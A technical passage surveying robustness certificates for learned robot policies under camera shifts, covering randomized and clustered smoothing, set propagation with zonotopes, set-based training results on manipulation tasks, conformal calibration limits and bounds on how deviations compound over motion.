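Holding $z$ fixed helps but doesn't remove the problem. Smoothing turns the jump between the two sides into a ramp, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ about 5.4% of draws give an offset of less than 50 mm and hit the post, which the original policy never did. Soh and Lim's theorem implies a collision rate of at least 5.0% for this slope.

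A robot can avoid averaging altogether by adding noise once and carrying out the single action $\pi(z, o+\varepsilon)$. The action may then still jump, but the probability of any event changes only gradually. If an unsafe action has probability $p$ before a shift of length $\delta$, its probability afterwards is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \delta/\sigma\big).$$

This bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma identifies which event, of all those with probability $p$ under one distribution, has the highest probability under another. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, that event is a half-space. A risk of 0.1% can rise to 0.5% after a shift of $\sigma/2$ and to 1.8% after a shift of $\sigma$. The bound holds for any diffusion or flow sampler, however many steps it takes, because the latent noise is independent of the noise added to the observation.

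### Medians and votes

Median smoothing uses the median of the noisy actions in each coordinate instead of the average. By the same lemma, after any shift of up to $\sigma/2$ the new median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy actions. If those percentiles are 48 mm and 53 mm, the smoothed command stays within that 5 mm interval. This bound depends on the policy's actual behaviour around one observation, so it can be far tighter than the slope bound, which assumes the worst possible network.

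The median also handles two routes better than the mean. If 80% of the noisy actions pass on the right, the median does too, and it still does after any shift shorter than $0.84\sigma$. With more routes it can still fail, because it is computed separately for each coordinate. If a policy chooses equally often between the plans (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the median is (1, 1, 1), a plan the policy never chooses.

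For a discrete choice, such as which side to pass on, the noisy copies can vote. If the winner and runner-up have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the winner stays the same for every shift shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big].$$

A vote of 90% to 10% gives a certified radius of $1.28\sigma$. A hybrid policy could certify its choice of side this way and use a smooth controller for the motion.

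Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* why the formula fails if the robot first discards some votes, for example because the proposed action would cause a collision. If a filter discards nine of every ten noisy copies and 90% of the rest agree, the winner has the votes of only 9% of all the copies, and the share discarded can change when the observation shifts. In one of their examples, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.10.

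Their correction keeps the filter but calculates each share as a fraction of all the draws, including those the filter discards. If the winner gets 9% of all draws and the runner-up gets 1%, the radius falls from $1.28\sigma$ to $0.49\sigma$. The ordinary formula remains valid if a fixed rule repairs infeasible actions instead of discarding them. Khilji and colleagues tested their certificates on image classifiers, not robots.

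### Smoothing each route separately

Figueiredo and colleagues designed clustered smoothing for models whose outputs fall into several separate groups. It runs the model on $N$ noisy inputs and clusters the outputs. For each coordinate within a cluster, it discards the lowest and highest fraction $\alpha$ of the values and averages the rest. It then picks one cluster's average at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. If some outputs go left and others go right, the method keeps them in separate clusters, so it doesn't average them into a path through the middle.

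The guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that the smoothed output lands in one of the boxes drawn around the clusters, and it holds for any shift up to a chosen length. Suppose there is a single cluster, its box holds 90% of the noisy outputs, and the smoothed output averages 30 noisy runs after trimming a fifth of the values at each end. With probability 97%, at most six of the 30 outputs fall outside the box. Trimming then removes every value beyond its sides, so the average of the rest must be inside. A shift of $\sigma/2$ can reduce the box's share from 90% to 78%, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 51%. A larger box that holds 99% of the outputs keeps the guarantee above 99.9% under the same shift, but it locates the action less precisely. Extra clusters can weaken the guarantee further, since a shift can also move outputs from one cluster to another.

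In one test, a simulated quadrotor chose between two gaps in a field of obstacles. Out of 100 flights, the original policy crashed 36 times, trimmed averaging without clusters crashed 41 times, and clustered smoothing crashed 10 times. Figueiredo and colleagues report that clustered smoothing had a 90% lower collision rate than ordinary smoothing, but the drop from 41 to 10 crashes is 76%. They also repeated the simulation 100 times, so the larger figure may be an average.

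The other test used recorded encounters with an oncoming driver who either turned or waited. A car set off whenever the smoothed model gave the oncoming driver a more than 95% chance of waiting. In 200 cases, both cars went at once 16.5% of the time with trimmed averaging, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clusters.

The theorem requires the same division into clusters for the original observation and every shifted one. A robot with a loose camera sees only the shifted image, so the theorem doesn't cover it if it regroups the outputs at each query. A division fixed in advance would satisfy the condition but might fit some scenes badly. The guarantee also applies only to one output at a time, not to a whole flight.

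In principle the method covers diffusion policies, because it accepts any fixed function with a random input, and the latent noise can be that input. Figueiredo and colleagues tested it on a normalising flow, which turns noise into an output by an invertible map, and on a policy that outputs a mixture of two Gaussians. Neither needs many sampling steps. Li and colleagues timed a 100-step diffusion policy at over 700 milliseconds per query, so 30 runs would take over 21 seconds in sequence, though less in parallel.

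### Certifying a whole episode

A guarantee for each action leaves open what happens over a task. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation once and acts on the result, without averaging. The adversary may change every observation by some $\delta_t$, subject to a budget for the whole episode:

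$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2} \;\le\; B.$$

The adversary may also watch the agent and save its budget for critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. The standard proof then fails because each change can depend on noise the agent has already drawn, so the noisy observations no longer follow a Gaussian distribution with a shifted mean.

Kumar and colleagues get round this in two steps. They show that an adversary gains nothing from randomness of its own. Then they show that, in the worst case, adapting is no better than spending the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. That returns the problem to two shifted Gaussians. If the episode reaches a given reward with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, it does so under attack with probability at least

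$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

Combining this bound over all reward thresholds gives a lower limit on the expected reward. This limit cannot be improved without assuming more about the task or the policy.

The theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of an episode, so an engineer could certify "the robot hit nothing" instead of a reward. If the noisy policy completes 10,000 trials without a collision, its true collision-free rate is at least 99.97%, with 95% confidence. The certified rate is then 99.2% for a total shift of $\sigma$, 92% for $2\sigma$ and 67% for $3\sigma$. Apart from the shift, the trial conditions must match those of the deployment, which a simulator may not reproduce.

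However, the budget covers the changes to all queries combined, and a camera that has moved alters every query. If a task takes 100 queries, a constant shift uses ten times as much of the budget as the same shift in a single query. In the earlier example of an 84 by 84 image, changing every value by 1/255 in all 100 queries would give a total length of 5.7, or 57 times a $\sigma$ of 0.1. Kumar and colleagues found the same difficulty in Pong, where they obtained useful certificates for a single round of about 100 steps, but the certificates didn't scale to a full game.

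On the short version of Pong and on CartPole, the reward certified against every possible attack was higher than the reward unprotected agents earned under an actual attack. Those figures came from 10,000 episodes each, at 95% confidence. The method also worked on Mountain Car, where the action is a continuous acceleration.

### What the noise costs

Policies often do badly on noisy observations. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid. The ordinary policy succeeded 95.8% of the time. Wrapping it in a smoothed vote with $\sigma = 0.10$ cut success to about 65%, and the policies Ahmed had trained to resist attacks fell to about the same level.

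The certificates were also small. The policy that performed best without smoothing had an average certified radius of 0.141, which corresponds to a change of 0.016 in each of the 75 entries of a robot's observation. Ahmed's attacks changed entries by up to 0.30. Distilling a policy for a large radius raised the average to 0.207 but lowered the policy's success rate without smoothing to 57.5%. Even a unanimous vote couldn't have given a much larger radius, since 500 noisy samples at Ahmed's confidence level cap it at 0.22.

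Training can recover some of the loss. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that earlier smoothed agents earned much less reward than unsmoothed ones even without an attack, and were hardly more robust. They attribute this to adding the noise only after training. For discrete actions, they train a network to remove the noise before the observation reaches the policy. For continuous actions, they train the policy itself with median smoothing. Under the strongest attacks, their agents earned on average 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents.

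Sun and colleagues also found that standard attacks had made smoothed agents look safer than they were. In the game Freeway, a standard attack lowered their own agent's score from 34.0 to 32.0, while an attack that accounted for the smoothing noise lowered it to 6.6.

Wang and colleagues train the policy to strengthen the certificate directly. Their training widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so that noise changes the choice less often. A second network, trained in the ordinary way, keeps the value estimates from drifting upwards. They report up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods, but the gap is undefined for a robot policy with continuous commands, which has no second-best action.

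### Compared with bounds from the weights

Smoothing works equally well for a small network and for a transformer with standard attention, and adding sampling steps doesn't loosen the bound. By contrast, bounds computed by multiplying the norms of a network's layers are enormous for large image policies, even before they compound over the sampling steps.

The slope bound holds with certainty, but only for the exact average, which the robot can't compute and must estimate from a finite number of runs. Given only that the actions lie within a 0.2 m range, it would need about 152,000 runs for 99.9% confidence that the estimate is within 1 mm of the exact average. With 30 runs, the error could be as large as 71 mm at the same confidence level. These figures assume that the actions split between the two ends of the range. If the actions instead vary with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the average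 of 30 runs is typically within about 1 mm. A network whose layers have limited slope needs only one run and has no sampling error.

Certificates based on medians, votes and clusters also rely on probabilities estimated from samples, so any of them can be wrong. Figueiredo and colleagues used 4,000 samples to certify a quadrotor action at 94% confidence. If a robot computes a new certificate at every query and each has at most a 0.1% chance of being invalid, up to one in 1,000 will be invalid on average. A valid certificate covers every shift within its radius, whereas conformal calibration covers shifts drawn at random.

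A smoothing certificate applies only to the policy with noise added to its inputs, unlike a bound computed from the weights, which applies to the network that the robot runs. Ahmed recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy because the smoothed one fails too often, so the robots run a policy that has no certificate. Ahmed uses the certified radius only to compare training methods.

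## Propagating sets of inputs and calibrating on rollouts

Set propagation certifies the network the robot runs, without adding noise to its inputs. An engineer chooses a set of inputs, such as every sensor reading within 0.1 of the current one, and computes an enclosure, a set that provably contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the enclosure contains no unsafe action, none of those inputs can produce one.

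### Zonotopes

The simplest enclosures are boxes, which give each number its own range. Box arithmetic ignores any link between the numbers. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2, it places $x - x$ anywhere between −1 and 1. A zonotope avoids this by writing all the numbers in terms of the same unknowns $\beta_k$:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\,c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_k \le 1\,\}.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre. Each column of $G$, called a generator, gives the direction in which one unknown moves the whole point. In the example, $x = 1.5 + 0.5\beta$, so $x - x$ is exactly 0. The zonotope's half-width in coordinate $j$ is $\sum_k |G_{jk}|$.

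A layer that computes $Wx + b$ turns this zonotope into one with centre $Wc + b$ and generators $WG$. The result is exact, and it takes about as much computation as running the layer once for the centre and once for each generator.

A ReLU is also exact if the neuron's range, from $l$ to $u$, stays on one side of zero. If the range straddles zero, the output follows a bent line that no zonotope can represent. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the bend in the parallelogram with the smallest area:

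$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\beta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-u\,l}{2(u-l)}.$$

The new unknown covers the gap between the sloping line and the true output. For a neuron that ranges from −1 to 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.25, so the enclosure runs from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

The earlier two-unit network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, shows how this loosens the enclosure. When $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, each unit gives $0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$. The $0.5x$ terms cancel, but the two $\pm 0.25$ terms don't, because each is a separate new unknown. The enclosure therefore runs from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true output is always 0.

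Later layers multiply this extra width by their weights. Wider ranges also mean that more neurons have input ranges that include zero, and each of those neurons adds more width, so the error can grow quickly with depth and with the size of the input set. Singh and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network with 34,688 hidden units, trained with verification in mind. Their method verified 97% of the test cases when each pixel could change by 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. Larger changes can also alter the network's answer, which may explain some of the drop. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, reports a similar difficulty with controllers, where early tools for propagating sets through a neural controller and a model of its environment often produced sets that were much too large.

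### How an enclosure differs from a Lipschitz constant

A single Lipschitz constant can cover all inputs, but an enclosure applies to only one region, so the engineer has to compute a new one for each observation and each size of perturbation. Like a local Lipschitz bound, an enclosure can be much tighter than a global constant. For the two-unit network, LipSDP gave a constant of 1. When $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, that constant allows the output to move by up to 1 from its value at $x = 0$, while the zonotope allows up to 0.5. When $x$ ranges from 1 to 2, the constant allows the output to move by up to 0.5 from its value at $x = 1.5$, while the zonotope allows no movement.

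The nominal action lies in the enclosure but not necessarily at its centre, so if the half-width is $w$, the action can change by up to $2w$.

An enclosure can bound the actions of a policy even if the policy jumps between them. The toy policy that passes a post 100 mm to one side or the other has an infinite $L_o$, but all its actions fit in an interval 200 mm long. But zonotopes are convex, so one that contains both routes also contains the straight path into the post. For a policy that starts from random noise, an engineer can usually avoid enclosing both routes by drawing the noise first, holding it fixed, and propagating only the set of observations. The enclosure still contains both routes if the noise vector is near the switch between them.

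Zonotopes have an advantage over ordinary Lipschitz constants inside a sampler. A sampling step computes $x + \tfrac1K v(x, o)$, where the partly formed action $x$ appears twice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the enclosure stays valid if both appearances share unknowns, which lets them cancel. For the field $v = -5x$ with ten steps, sharing unknowns halves the zonotope's width at each step, leaving 0.1% of the original width at the end. With separate unknowns, the width would grow by half at each step and by a factor of 57.7 overall, which matches the bound from the ordinary constant. In a real velocity network, every neuron that straddles zero adds an unknown that does not cancel, so part of this advantage is lost.

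### A policy built for set propagation

Huang and colleagues applied this to the policy from the opening camera experiment, whose design comes from *VITA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). One encoder processes the camera image, a second expands the demonstrated actions to the same number of dimensions, and the flow runs from the image encoding to the action encoding. A decoder then turns the result into commands. Because the flow starts from the image, the velocity network doesn't need the image as a separate input and can be a plain stack of layers. Gao and colleagues designed the policy for speed, and it ran 1.9 times as fast as conventional flow matching. It is also deterministic, which helps verification because one enclosure covers everything the policy can do for a given set of observations.

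The image encoder is still too deep for set propagation, so Huang and colleagues freeze it and start the propagation after it. Two pretrained ResNet18 networks, one for the fixed camera and one for the wrist camera, together produce 1,024 numbers, which a linear layer compresses to 32. These 32 numbers, the robot's own readings and a description of the task then pass through an affine layer, one Euler step and a decoder that outputs the 70 numbers of the action chunk. Huang and colleagues also replace the original design's smooth activation, which would have added error at every neuron, with ReLU. They replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine map once training ends.

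The input set is a box around the 32 numbers with a half-width of 0.240 in every coordinate. This half-width is the 95th percentile of how much the 32 numbers changed in held-out states when the fixed camera was moved at random by up to 1° and 1 mm per coordinate.

An ordinary trained network gives uselessly wide enclosures even for a box of this size. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) address this in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* by adding the size of the enclosure to the training loss. They developed the method for classifiers. They note that networks trained against attacks can be robust yet hard to verify because their relaxation errors stay large. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the method to train and verify a network that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

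For the robot policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \omega\,\max(0,\ \bar\rho - r).$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average relative width of the enclosures, and $r$ is its target. An enclosure's relative width is the half-width of its widest entry divided by the length of the whole action vector. The weight $\omega$ rises when $\bar\rho$ is above $r$ and falls when it is below. Only the layers after the 32-number interface change during this stage. Training one policy takes about 14 minutes on a single GPU.

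### Results on the drawer task

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning the same policy to put the bowl in the drawer. One was ordinary fine-tuning. Consistency training penalised differences between the actions for the original and the shifted view, adversarial training penalised the largest deviation an attack could find inside the 32-dimensional box, and set-based training penalised the width of the enclosure. The 99% radius comes from random camera shifts, while the attack and enclosure values are computed over the box. The last column gives the looseness ratio between those two values.

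| Training | 99% radius, three runs | Median radius | Strongest attack found | Enclosure half-width | Median looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.62–0.76 | 321–691 | 933 |
| Consistency | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 0.201 | 0.62–0.75 | 371–693 | 935 |
| Adversarial | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 0.138 | 0.26–0.45 | 171–506 | 1,224 |
| Set-based | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.10–0.19 | 1.7–3.3 | 16 |

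Set-based training had the smallest radius in every run. The benchmark runs on the robosuite simulator, whose *Composite Controllers* documentation includes an example that maps one unit of command to 50 mm of movement or 0.5 radians of rotation. At that scale, the median radius falls from 9.6 mm to 5.6 mm, or from 5.5° to 3.2°, per control step.

Adversarial training achieved more than half of that reduction. The comparison excludes its first run because the policy failed the 85% success check. In the other two runs, its radius was 1.22 and 1.48 times the set-based radius. Adversarial training barely tightened the enclosure, as Koller and colleagues would predict.

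More realistic training images also helped. In a separate comparison, policies trained on flat distortions of the image had a mean radius of 0.301. Training on images from simulated camera movements instead lowered it to 0.171, and adding the set-based penalty lowered it further to 0.101.

Success rates limited several design choices. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty directly to the 1,024 numbers from the image encoder, they got narrow enclosures, but the best policy succeeded only 50% of the time with the camera in place and 48% with it moved. Policies with tighter targets never succeeded. Fitting a separate box to each training run, instead of using 0.240 for all, made one of the three set-based policies fail the check. With the shared box, all three passed, and they passed again on new trials, succeeding 86% to 88% of the time with the camera in place and 92% to 98% with it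 moved. Each rate comes from only 50 trials, so a policy with a true success rate of 80% would pass one such check about one time in five.

### Results on ten tasks

In the ten-task test, both methods used flat image distortions, and the set-based method also added its penalty. Each pair of success rates gives the rate with the camera in place, then the rate with the camera moved.

| Task | Radius, distortions only | Radius, set-based | Success, distortions only | Success, set-based |
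|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | 0.132 | 0.048 | 60%, 58% | 30%, 34% |
| Cream cheese and butter in basket | 0.137 | 0.083 | 42%, 52% | 44%, 42% |
| Stove on, moka pot on stove | 0.147 | 0.089 | 84%, 90% | 92%, 96% |
| Bowl in drawer | 0.250 | 0.293 | 98%, 100% | 94%, 92% |
| Two mugs on plates | 0.180 | 0.075 | 68%, 74% | 42%, 50% |
| Book in caddy | 0.163 | 0.050 | 96%, 84% | 96%, 92% |
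| Mug on plate, pudding beside it | 0.134 | 0.119 | 42%, 38% | 68%, 62% |
| Soup and cream cheese in basket | 0.430 | 0.084 | 78%, 66% | 48%, 62% |
| Two moka pots on stove | 0.086 | 0.084 | 28%, 32% | 14%, 12% |
| Mug in microwave | 0.161 | 0.053 | 78%, 74% | 60%, 62% |

The radius roughly halved in the median task. But in four of the five tasks with the largest reductions, success with the camera in place also fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, so some of the median improvement reflects policies that got worse at their tasks.

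Only three tasks allow a comparison between capable policies. Set-based training passed the 85% check on the stove, drawer and book tasks, while the other method passed only on the drawer. Huang and colleagues count the stove and book as tasks that set-based training recovered, but the other method scored 84% in its weaker condition on both, missing the check by one trial out of 50 each time. The radius fell clearly on the stove and book tasks. It rose slightly on the drawer task, whereas it fell in all three runs of the main study. With one training run per method, the ten-task results can't show whether that rise was chance.

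### What the enclosure proves

The proof starts from the 32 numbers at the interface and shows that if they stay inside a fixed box, the action stays inside the enclosure. Nobody has proved that every camera shift of up to 1° and 1 mm keeps the numbers inside the box. Huang and colleagues tested 100 new starting positions for each of three sets of random shifts, checking 16 moments per position. The numbers stayed in the box at all 16 moments for 100%, 92% and 76% of the positions in the three sets.

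The box is also larger than necessary. A camera shift has six coordinates, so at any one moment the possible shifts produce encodings on a surface of at most six dimensions within the 32-dimensional space. No camera shift produces the other encodings in the box. The attacks that changed an ordinary policy's command by up to 0.76 may therefore not correspond to any real camera movement.

Even where the proof applies, the enclosure is too wide to be useful as a safety certificate. Commands on this benchmark lie between −1 and 1, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*. The enclosure's widest entry has a half-width of 1.7 to 3.3, so it is wider than the whole range of possible commands and excludes few or none of them. Huang and colleagues call these enclosures informative, which is fair in comparison with half-widths in the hundreds.

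For a second bound, Huang and colleagues measured how far each sampled shift moved the 32 numbers and propagated a box of exactly that size instead of a fixed one. No test case exceeded the resulting bound. Its median at the 99% level was 1.9 for set-based training and about 950 for ordinary fine-tuning. Two commands between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a bound of 1.9 is almost as weak as no bound.

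A guarantee for every camera shift would need a proof of how the camera's position affects the 32 numbers, through image formation and the frozen encoder. Huang and colleagues say this is the step that would move their result towards an end-to-end guarantee.

### Calibrating on rollouts

The reported guarantee for the radii of 0.191 and 0.111 comes from conformal calibration, which requires only a list of measured deviations and does not use the enclosure. As in the opening experiment, each starting position gives one score, which combines its 16 moments because moments from the same run are not independent.

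Take $n$ calibration scores and one new score, and suppose that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* states the result. If no two scores are equal, the 2025 paper gives

$$P\big(S_{\text{new}} \le S_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1},$$

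where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. For 200 scores and a 99% guarantee, $k$ has to be at least $201 \times 0.99 = 198.99$. That makes it 199, so the radius is the second-largest score.

The argument also limits how low a miss rate calibration can guarantee. The highest available threshold is the largest score, and the new score exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 200 rollouts, the miss rate can't go below 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a safety requirement allowed one miss in a million, calibration would need 999,999 rollouts, which would take a physical arm about 1.9 years of continuous running at one minute each.

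Multiplying the largest score by a safety factor doesn't overcome the limit without some assumption about rare events. Suppose one shift in 201 makes the command swing across its full range, and the others barely affect it. A sample of 200 shifts misses the dangerous one 37% of the time, and any moderate multiple of the largest score is then far too small.

The ten-task figures may exceed this limit. The drawer radius in that comparison comes from five starting positions. If each counts as one unit, calibration supports at most 5/6, or 83%, rather than the stated 99%.

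### What the 99% refers to

The probability $k/(n+1)$ is an average over possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains that the coverage for the one set an engineer has can be higher or lower. For independent scores with a continuous distribution, the true coverage of the 199th of 200 scores follows a Beta distribution with parameters 199 and 2. It falls below 99% for about 40% of calibration sets, and an engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that it is at least 97.6%. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* notes that a larger calibration set reduces this variation. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in a million would take about three million rollouts without a single excess.

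The 99% also averages over camera shifts, and a camera that has moved usually stays moved. Calibration gives the same 1% miss rate whether every robot exceeds the radius in one task out of a hundred or one robot in a hundred has a bad shift and exceeds it in every task until somebody fixes the camera.

The guarantee also does not cover the worst shift in the range. Huang and colleagues draw each of the six coordinates uniformly and independently, so the chance that all six are within 10% of their limits is one in a million. If a command responds linearly and equally strongly to all six coordinates, the worst shift changes it by about 1.7 times the 99th percentile of the change under random shifts. A real mount that sags or heats up may move the camera in the same direction every time, and if the command is especially sensitive to that direction, the calibrated radius no longer applies.

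The scope of a conformal guarantee depends on which rollouts are used for calibration. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates an alarm on successful rollouts, which limits how often the alarm goes off during a successful rollout. This doesn't limit how often the alarm misses a failure, because the calibration set contains no failed rollouts.

In the camera study, the 16 moments for each starting position come from stored runs of two reference policies with the camera unshifted. Every policy under test responds to those same moments, and the robot never carries out the changed command. If the robot did act on commands from a shifted camera, each wrong command would move the arm away from the stored run, and the policy would have to act from positions outside the calibration.

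## From bounded actions to bounded robot motion

A bound on one action limits how far a camera shift can push the arm off course in one step, but it doesn't limit how much the deviations build up over a task. Once the arm is off course, the next image differs because both the camera and the arm have moved, and the policy responds to both changes.

### How deviations build up

Write $x$ for the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper, and $f$ for the dynamics, which turn the state and action at one control step into the state at the next:

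$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k).$$

Let $A$ and $B$ be the Lipschitz constants of $f$ in the state and in the action. Now compare two runs that start in the same state and use the same latent noise at every query, one with the camera in place and one with it shifted by $\delta$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between their states. If the observation changes by no more than the state does, the two observations differ by at most $\Delta + \delta$, and the actions by at most $L_o(\Delta + \delta)$. One step later, the distance $\Delta'$ satisfies

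$$\Delta' \;\le\; (A + B L_o)\,\Delta + B L_o\,\delta.$$

(With camera images, a further constant has to relate movement of the robot to change in the image.)

Suppose the policy commands a velocity ten times a second, and the arm stays still unless commanded to move. Then $A = 1$ and $B = 0.1$. Suppose also that $L_o = 5$, so a 1 mm change in the observed position changes the commanded velocity by up to 5 mm/s. With a 1 mm camera shift, each step can multiply the distance by 1.5 and add 0.5 mm. The bound is then 0.5 mm after one step, 57 mm after ten and 3.3 m after twenty (two seconds).

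Some policies do reach this bound. If the gripper should stay at position $g$ and the policy reads its position as $y$, the command $a = 5(y - g)$ drives the gripper away from $g$, and the distance between the two runs grows exactly as the bound allows. With the command $a = -5(y - g)$, the gripper moves towards $g$ and the two runs stay within 1 mm of each other. Both policies have $L_o = 5$ because the constant does not depend on the direction of the response.

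To keep the direction, treat the policy and the robot as one system. Let $\lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the map from one state to the next with the policy choosing the action. Then

$$\Delta' \;\le\; \lambda\,\Delta + B L_o\,\delta.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the motion contracts and the distance never exceeds $B L_o \delta/(1-\lambda)$, however long the task lasts. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and the other numbers as before, the limit is 2.5 mm instead of 3.3 m. (A sampler that contracts doesn't guarantee this.)

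If the distance between the shifted and unshifted runs is at most $R$, then, as with a single action, the probability that the shifted run enters an unsafe region is at most the probability that the unshifted run comes within $R$ of it. This requires constants that hold for every noise vector, but a local constant may fail for some draws at each query. If it holds for 99.9% of draws, the chance that it fails in at least one of 100 queries is about 9.5%.

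### Getting the motion to contract

One way to guarantee contraction is to make $A + B L_o$ less than 1, which requires

$$L_o \;<\; \frac{1 - A}{B}.$$

This is a case of the small-gain theorem from control engineering, by which a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Here the robot's gain from action to state is $B/(1-A)$ and the policy's gain is $L_o$. With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$, the robot's gain is 1, so any policy with $L_o$ below 1 meets this condition.

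No policy can meet this condition if $A$ is 1 or more. An arm that stays where the last command left it has $A = 1$. A balancing robot has $A$ above 1, because a small lean grows into a larger one unless the policy corrects it. Lowering $L_o$ too far makes such a robot unstable, as happened with the simulated humanoid.

The format of the commands can determine whether the small-gain condition holds. The stabilising policy $a = -5(y - g)$ commands velocities and fails the condition. If the policy instead commands the gripper's next position, $0.5y + 0.5g$, and the arm reaches it exactly, the next position depends only on the command, so $A = 0$, $B = 1$ and $L_o = 0.5$. The condition now holds and gives the exact limit, 1 mm. The robot moves identically in both cases, but with position commands the cancellation between the current position and the correction happens inside the policy's output,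 where $L_o$ can include it.

Most arms also have a fast low-level controller that pulls the joints towards the commanded position. It can bring $A$ below 1 by returning the arm to the commanded path after a disturbance. But it follows that path just as closely when the path is wrong, and the policy's feedback still enters through $B L_o$.

Contraction can't remove the error that the camera introduces. Under the stabilising policy, the gripper comes to rest where the shifted reading equals $g$, so it ends up 1 mm off at any stable gain. Lowering the gain from 5 to 0.5 only delays this, leaving the gripper 0.64 mm off after twenty steps instead of 1 mm.

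### Stability copied from an expert

Demonstrators usually keep the robot stable, so a policy that copies them closely should keep it stable too. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose the learned action differs from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state of some region around the target. Let $\lambda_*$ be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop with the expert in control. The distance between the learned motion and the expert's then satisfies

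$$\Delta' \;\le\; \lambda_*\,\Delta + B\,(L_o\,\delta + \varepsilon).$$

The expert's factor $\lambda_*$ multiplies the existing deviation, and the learned policy's sensitivity multiplies only the sensor error. With $\lambda_* = 0.8$, the same $B$, $L_o$ and $\delta$ as before, and a copying error of up to 5 mm/s, the limit on the deviation is 5 mm. Sensor error and copying error each contribute half of this limit.

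The theorem assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz, that the policy observes the robot's full state, and that the expert steers the robot to a single resting point by minimising a smooth, strongly convex cost. The sensor and copying errors must also be small enough to keep the robot inside the region, because $\varepsilon$ applies only there.

Finding $\varepsilon$ is the hard part, because training gives the error only on demonstrated states and the theorem needs the largest error over the whole region. A Lipschitz limit helps bound the error at the other states. If every state lies within $h$ of a demonstrated one and the expert has constant $L_*$, then $\varepsilon$ is at most the largest error on the demonstrations plus $(L_o + L_*)h$. Al Makdah and colleagues bound the probability that a given number of demonstrations leaves some state farther than $h$ from every demonstrated one. The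 number required rises steeply with the dimension of the state. For a seven-joint arm, it takes at least ten million demonstrated states to put every state within a tenth of the region's radius of a demonstrated one, and camera images have far more than seven dimensions.

One simulation tested the method on a path-following vehicle whose expert had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A policy with a limit of 1 copied the expert exactly, and so performed worse with added errors of up to 0.5 in the measured state. A policy with a limit of 0.1 hardly reacted to those errors but followed the path poorly even without them. A wheeled robot whose expert had a constant of 16.65 showed the same pattern with limits of 50 and 0.5. None of these policies was generative, and each learned from an expert with a single correct action in every state.

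The vehicle also shows why $\lambda_*$ depends on the choice of distance. In Euclidean distance, $\lambda_*$ is at least 1 even though the expert is stable. A vehicle that starts 1 m to the side at the right speed is still 1 m to the side one step later, because the control input changes its velocity before its position. Over many steps, the error shrinks by roughly 2% per step. A contraction proof for such a system has to use a distance that weights position and velocity errors suitably, and converting the result back to millimetres loosens the bound.

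### Action chunks

A policy that outputs a chunk of $H$ actions doesn't use a new image until it has executed some or all of them. Suppose the robot executes the whole chunk and every action in it has constant $L_o$. With $A = 1$, the distance after one chunk satisfies

$$\Delta' \;\le\; (1 + H B L_o)\,\Delta + H B L_o\,\delta.$$

The table applies this to twenty control steps with the earlier numbers. The last column gives the error that builds up between two queries if an outside disturbance pushes the arm 0.5 mm at every step.

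| Chunk length | Queries | Bound for a 1 mm camera shift | Uncorrected disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3,324 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 4 | 149 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 10 | 2 | 35 mm | 5 mm |
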